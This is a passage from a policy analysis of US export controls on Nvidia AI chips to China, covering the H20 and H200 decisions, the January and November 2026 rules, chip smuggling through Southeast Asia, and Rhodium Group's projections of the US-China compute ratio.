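The best defence of bargaining is that Washington had to offer China something. China's rare earth restrictions threatened American carmakers and arms manufacturers, and Rhodium Group read the H20 reversal as an implicit admission that such pressure worked. Allen did not discuss rare earths in his testimony, so he left open what Washington should have offered instead. If the rare earth magnets were for missiles, the United States would have been trading one security interest for another, and a rule against trading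 security for commerce would not settle whether it should have done so.

The June agreement doesn't fit that defence well, because it included no promise on military magnets. Washington could also offer to lift its tariffs and its newest export curbs, which Lutnick called "countermeasures" to the slow delivery of magnets, according to CNN.

The two sides' concessions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Once an H20 chip is in a Chinese data centre, Washington cannot take it back, and it will run AI models for years. China grants mineral licences one shipment at a time and can stop at any time. In October 2025, after a new American rule extended restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, China announced much wider rare-earth controls, then suspended them for a year. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, a 2026 study by four other CSIS scholars, reports that Chinese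 rare-earth shipments to Japan fell 78 percent in the first two months of restrictions imposed that January.

The difference is smaller than it first appears, because Washington can also revoke chip licences and China cannot recover magnets it has already shipped. Both sides are trying to gain time, China to make its own chips and the United States to find other sources of rare earths. An exchange like this could favour Washington if it built up those supplies quickly and kept China from buying advanced chipmaking machines.

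But the talks also affected the equipment controls. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* that the administration had not tightened them because it feared reigniting the trade war. The CSIS scholars write that since the truce of October 2025, Washington has in effect paused every export control action that could affect China. By Allen's ranking, forgoing tighter equipment controls is a larger concession than allowing H20 sales.

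Some critics object more to the terms than to bargaining itself. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, speaking at the same event as Winter-Levy, said the administration was treating the H20 "as akin to soybeans" and could have got much more for it. His complaint is compatible with a trade on better terms, which Sullivan's position rules out.

### Allies and the ZTE precedent

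The equipment controls depend on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make machines that China cannot easily replace. Both governments were reluctant to join. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan could accept the lost sales but not a conflict with the United States. The Biden administration imposed its own controls first. Estevez described this at the time as "a down payment" to show allies that the United States would bear some of the cost.

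Kaushik fears that the H20 deal has undone this work. He said that Washington had asked the Dutch and Japanese to match its security controls, and that they could now reply that "tomorrow we may decide to sell to China" for a better trade deal. Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security described a war game her centre ran to simulate future trade conflicts. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to De-Risk From China* (2025), the teams playing other countries "froze" their efforts to reduce reliance on China once the United States put a trade deal first.

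A war game is weak evidence of what governments will do, and Kilcrease herself asked how well the result would apply to the real world. If Suzuki is right that Japan joined mostly because of American pressure, Washington can apply that pressure again regardless of what it has sold to China. But the pressure would be harder to justify, because allied companies would be giving up sales for a policy that Washington had relaxed for Nvidia.

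The CSIS scholars also argue that before these disputes the United States "never treated" export controls as bargaining chips. Trump's reversal on ZTE shows that this claim is too strong. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE because it had lied about punishing staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Trump publicly linked the case to the trade deal he was negotiating with China. In June, ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance monitors chosen by the United States. The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July.

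ZTE is a precedent for mixing export controls with trade talks, but an imperfect one for the H20. The ban on ZTE was a penalty for misconduct, and penalties often end in a settlement. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 because of what the chip could do, and its capabilities had not changed by July.

The ZTE case is better evidence of how China responds when Washington backs down. Allen told the senators that Chinese leaders saw the ban as a turning point and used it to justify their drive for self-reliance. Lifting it after three months did not reassure them, and YMTC began removing its American suppliers the following year. The 2025 restrictions on design software lasted only weeks, but the CSIS scholars report that Beijing moved funding to Chinese developers and kept up the effort after Washington relented. When Washington imposes a control for leverage and then withdraws it, China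 has another reason to replace American products and can still buy them while it does so.

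## What happened to the argument from the H200 decision to December 2026

On 8 December 2025, six days after Allen's Senate testimony, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China. The US government would take 25 percent of the revenue, up from 15 percent for the H20. Three scholars at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, assessed the decision in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia’s H200 Chips to China*. One of them, Michael Horowitz, called it a "unilateral concession". The US government's share would come out of Nvidia's sales, and Beijing would give up nothing.

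The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory:

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

The H200 has the same processing score as the H100, which puts it far above the 2023 limit. Its memory is only a fifth faster than the H20's, which cuts the time to read a 70-billion-parameter model from 17.5 milliseconds to 14.6, so a single user would notice little difference. Like the H100, it is far ahead of the H20 in training and in serving many users at once.

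Chris McGuire, another of the CFR scholars and a former National Security Council official, used China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the controls to estimate that Nvidia might export three million H200s to China in 2026. That many chips would at least triple the AI compute China could add at home that year, and Huawei didn't plan to make a chip as good as the H200 for at least two years. If those figures were right, the decision would give up much of what Allen wanted the controls to protect.

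### Allen's objections and his forecast

Allen argued against the decision the next day on CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast*. Executives at American AI companies told Albergotti (2025), in *The biggest fear in the AI race*, that Chinese firms would use H200s to build data centres around the world and undercut them on price. Allen shared this concern, telling the news site Semafor that the Chinese were "willing to lose hundreds of billions of dollars just to gain market share" and had state-backed industrial espionage on a massive scale. His argument concerns who wins foreign customers, so it gives some support to Dean Ball's view that the controls are really about economic competition.

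Allen also predicted that Nvidia was "going to sell a lot of chips to China" because Huawei's chips were "lousy", which he attributed to export controls. Nvidia replied that the controls had only helped America's foreign competitors.

White House officials told Albergotti they wanted to keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the best chips and "hooked" on American technology. They also said too few H200s would reach China to threaten American cloud companies abroad. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if H200s are scarce, most Chinese developers will have to write software for Huawei's chips anyway.

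Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, defended the decision as a return to an older policy. He wrote that Washington had let rivals buy technology some way behind the leading edge for decades. He thought the existing controls were stuck in a "messy middle" that hurt Nvidia without stopping Huawei. Allen had made a similar complaint about half-measures in March 2025, but he wanted to fix the problem with better enforcement.

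### The rule of January 2026

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States that had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit improved on the 2023 thresholds, which did not account for memory.

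Applicants must show that the buyer screens its customers, and must list any remote users from China and several other countries. An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment. Companies headquartered in China still face a presumption of denial if they want the chips for sites abroad, which partly addresses the fear executives had expressed to Semafor.

Another condition resembles Allen's argument about scarce supply. The exporter must certify that its Chinese sales will not delay any American order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. TSMC makes the H200 on nearly the same process as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. If BIS applied the condition strictly, newly made H200s probably could not meet it while Blackwells are scarce.

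The rule caps shipments of a chip to China at 50 percent of the number shipped to customers in the United States, but sets no absolute limit. Nvidia could send China a million H200s if it had supplied two million to American customers. Reaching McGuire's figure of three million would require supplying six million to American customers.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States before going to China, and the government can charge a tariff when they arrive. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington simultaneously raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. The rate was 25 percent, equal to the share Trump had announced. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, one of the main objections to the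 H20 arrangement.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said in the bureau's announcement that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", an outcome that depended on China buying the chips.

### Beijing's refusal

China told its customs authorities to block H200s and warned its technology companies not to buy them unless necessary, according to BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China*. Even David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip and outfoxing the American strategy, according to a headline carried in Roy's *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026). Allen discussed the block on his podcast on 22 January, in *The Future of Nvidia's H200 in China*.

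Despite the earlier refusal, Nvidia had received permission to sell H200s to China by 24 March, when Allen returned to the subject, according to CSIS. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, treats withdrawing the licences as something Washington might still do, so they were apparently still in force then. It is unclear how many H200s have arrived.

Beijing's behaviour fits Allen's claim that no American policy will persuade it to give up self-sufficiency. Tang and Tran (2026) reached the same view in February in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. They expected H200 sales to help Chinese companies train advanced models in the short term, but saw no sign that the sales were changing China's push to make its own chips.

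The block counts against Allen in two other ways. He forecast large sales because Nvidia's chips were much better than Huawei's and Chinese companies wanted them, but the Chinese government overruled the companies, at least at first. The block also suggests that buying American chips would hold back Huawei, since Beijing would otherwise have had little reason to stop it. White House officials had made this point to Semafor in December, citing early signs of Chinese limits as evidence that imports would weaken the incentive to build a domestic alternative. They were probably right about the incentive, but a policy of keeping China dependent on American chips cannot work if Beijing sees the danger and can refuse them.

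The H200 concession gave China much less compute in early 2026 than its critics or supporters had expected. Beijing could also turn it down because Chinese companies had other ways to use Nvidia's chips.

### Smuggled and rented chips

In March 2026, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, for smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Allen covered the case and the H200 permission in the same podcast episode, one of his last as host before he left CSIS.

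A much larger case concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. It became front-page news in November 2026 because of a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with one of its executives. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimated that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably made up almost half of China's AI compute. Smuggling was always illegal, but a Chinese company could usually legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy.

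The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for smuggling in trade statistics. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are worth 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The gap alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because such gaps are common and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones.

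Nanos and colleagues put this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026, over 180 times what Nvidia earned from H20s under its 2025 licences. They also estimate from private data that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts in total. That is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, at 1.5 to 2 kilowatts each, including cooling and the rest of the server.

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China illegally, though he had earlier insisted there was no evidence of smuggling. The senators did not learn how many chips were involved, and McGuire wrote in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang's answers about the number sent to Megaspeed were "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he had not known at the time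 that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have yet to determine whether anyone else at Nvidia knew.

McGuire thinks Nvidia had reason to be suspicious of Megaspeed. The company became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a newly created Singapore company took it over and three weeks after Washington barred sales to Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers.

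All this bears out Allen's warning in March 2025 about loopholes and weak enforcement. Chinese companies would hardly have gone to such trouble if they had enough compute or could have bought it from Huawei. But if Grunewald is right, the controls had kept much less computing power from China than the rules implied, so a negotiator who relaxed them would have given up less than Allen supposed.

### The November rule and the Shenzhen meeting

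On 16 November 2026, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the administration published its most important new chip control. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any overseas data centre that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are going to companies headquartered in the United States and the supplier reports the shipments.

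Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for a significant volume at a combined TPP of 12 million across linked data centres, or about 760 H200s or 5,000 H20s. Divyansh Kaushik had said that 2,700 H20s were enough for a military supercomputer, so a Chinese company could still rent more than that without triggering the rule. The threshold makes more sense as a limit on the size of China's AI industry, which was also Allen's concern.

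Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold had 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Nanos and colleagues say the effects were quick, citing reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. They also point out that a gap remains, because Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

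BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Treasury Secretary Bessent had bargained with the H20 restriction in 2025, but now his department was closing a loophole just before a summit. This suggests that the administration had not come to see every chip control as something to trade. The rule also ended the general pause on new controls that CSIS scholars had described earlier in the year.

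In the same month, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended one part of the pause. It delayed until 10 January 2027 the rule that would extend restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which Washington had first suspended after the October 2025 truce. The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have settled the larger questions about chips. About two weeks later, Rhodium Group still thought Trump could go either way, and expected fear of Chinese retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict controls.

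The new rule is open to bargaining because BIS will review licence applications case by case. A later negotiator could let Chinese companies back into overseas data centres by granting licences, without changing the rule.

Controls written into law would be harder to trade away. On 5 December, McGuire expected Congress to pass several measures by the end of the year. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. According to McGuire, it would stop the administration from going further than the H200 but would not reverse the H200 decision. The MATCH Act deals with the controls Allen considers most important. It would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are a generation older than EUV machines and the most advanced that China can still buy.

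### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compared two policies by the ratio of all the compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under the strict policy, Washington stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how many chips China can make for itself:

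| | 2027 | 2030, low Chinese output | 2030, high Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

These projections depend on how fast American companies build as well as on policy, but they support Allen's claim that controls can preserve a large lead in compute if Washington enforces them. They also support his emphasis on chipmaking equipment. Under the strict policy, the American lead in 2030 is more than three times as large if Chinese output stays low, and equipment controls are the main way the United States can keep it low.

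In the table, a strict policy with high Chinese output ends at 5 to 1, and so does a transactional policy with low output. The argument for selling therefore depends on access to American chips holding back Chinese chipmakers enough to turn the high-output case into the low one. Washington would then lose nothing by 2030 and would have earned the revenue. Allen's examples of solar cells, electric cars and YMTC are reasons to doubt that access would have this effect. So is Beijing's handling of the H20 and H200, because it let in few American chips while it kept funding its own industry.

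Rhodium thinks Washington will most likely mix the two policies without committing to either, while China keeps working towards self-sufficiency. That would be close to what Allen called the worst available policy.

How much this matters depends on timing. Rhodium Group links the dispute to the prospect that AI systems will soon build their own successors without human help. If the first to build such systems gains a decisive lead, the difference between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 in 2027 could matter more than anything in the 2030 columns. Allen estimates that the United States could lead by no more than a year or two, and in that case even so short a lead would be a strong reason to keep the controls. If the effects of such systems arrive gradually, as Huang and others expect, a short lead is worth less, and what China would offer in return for the chips matters more.
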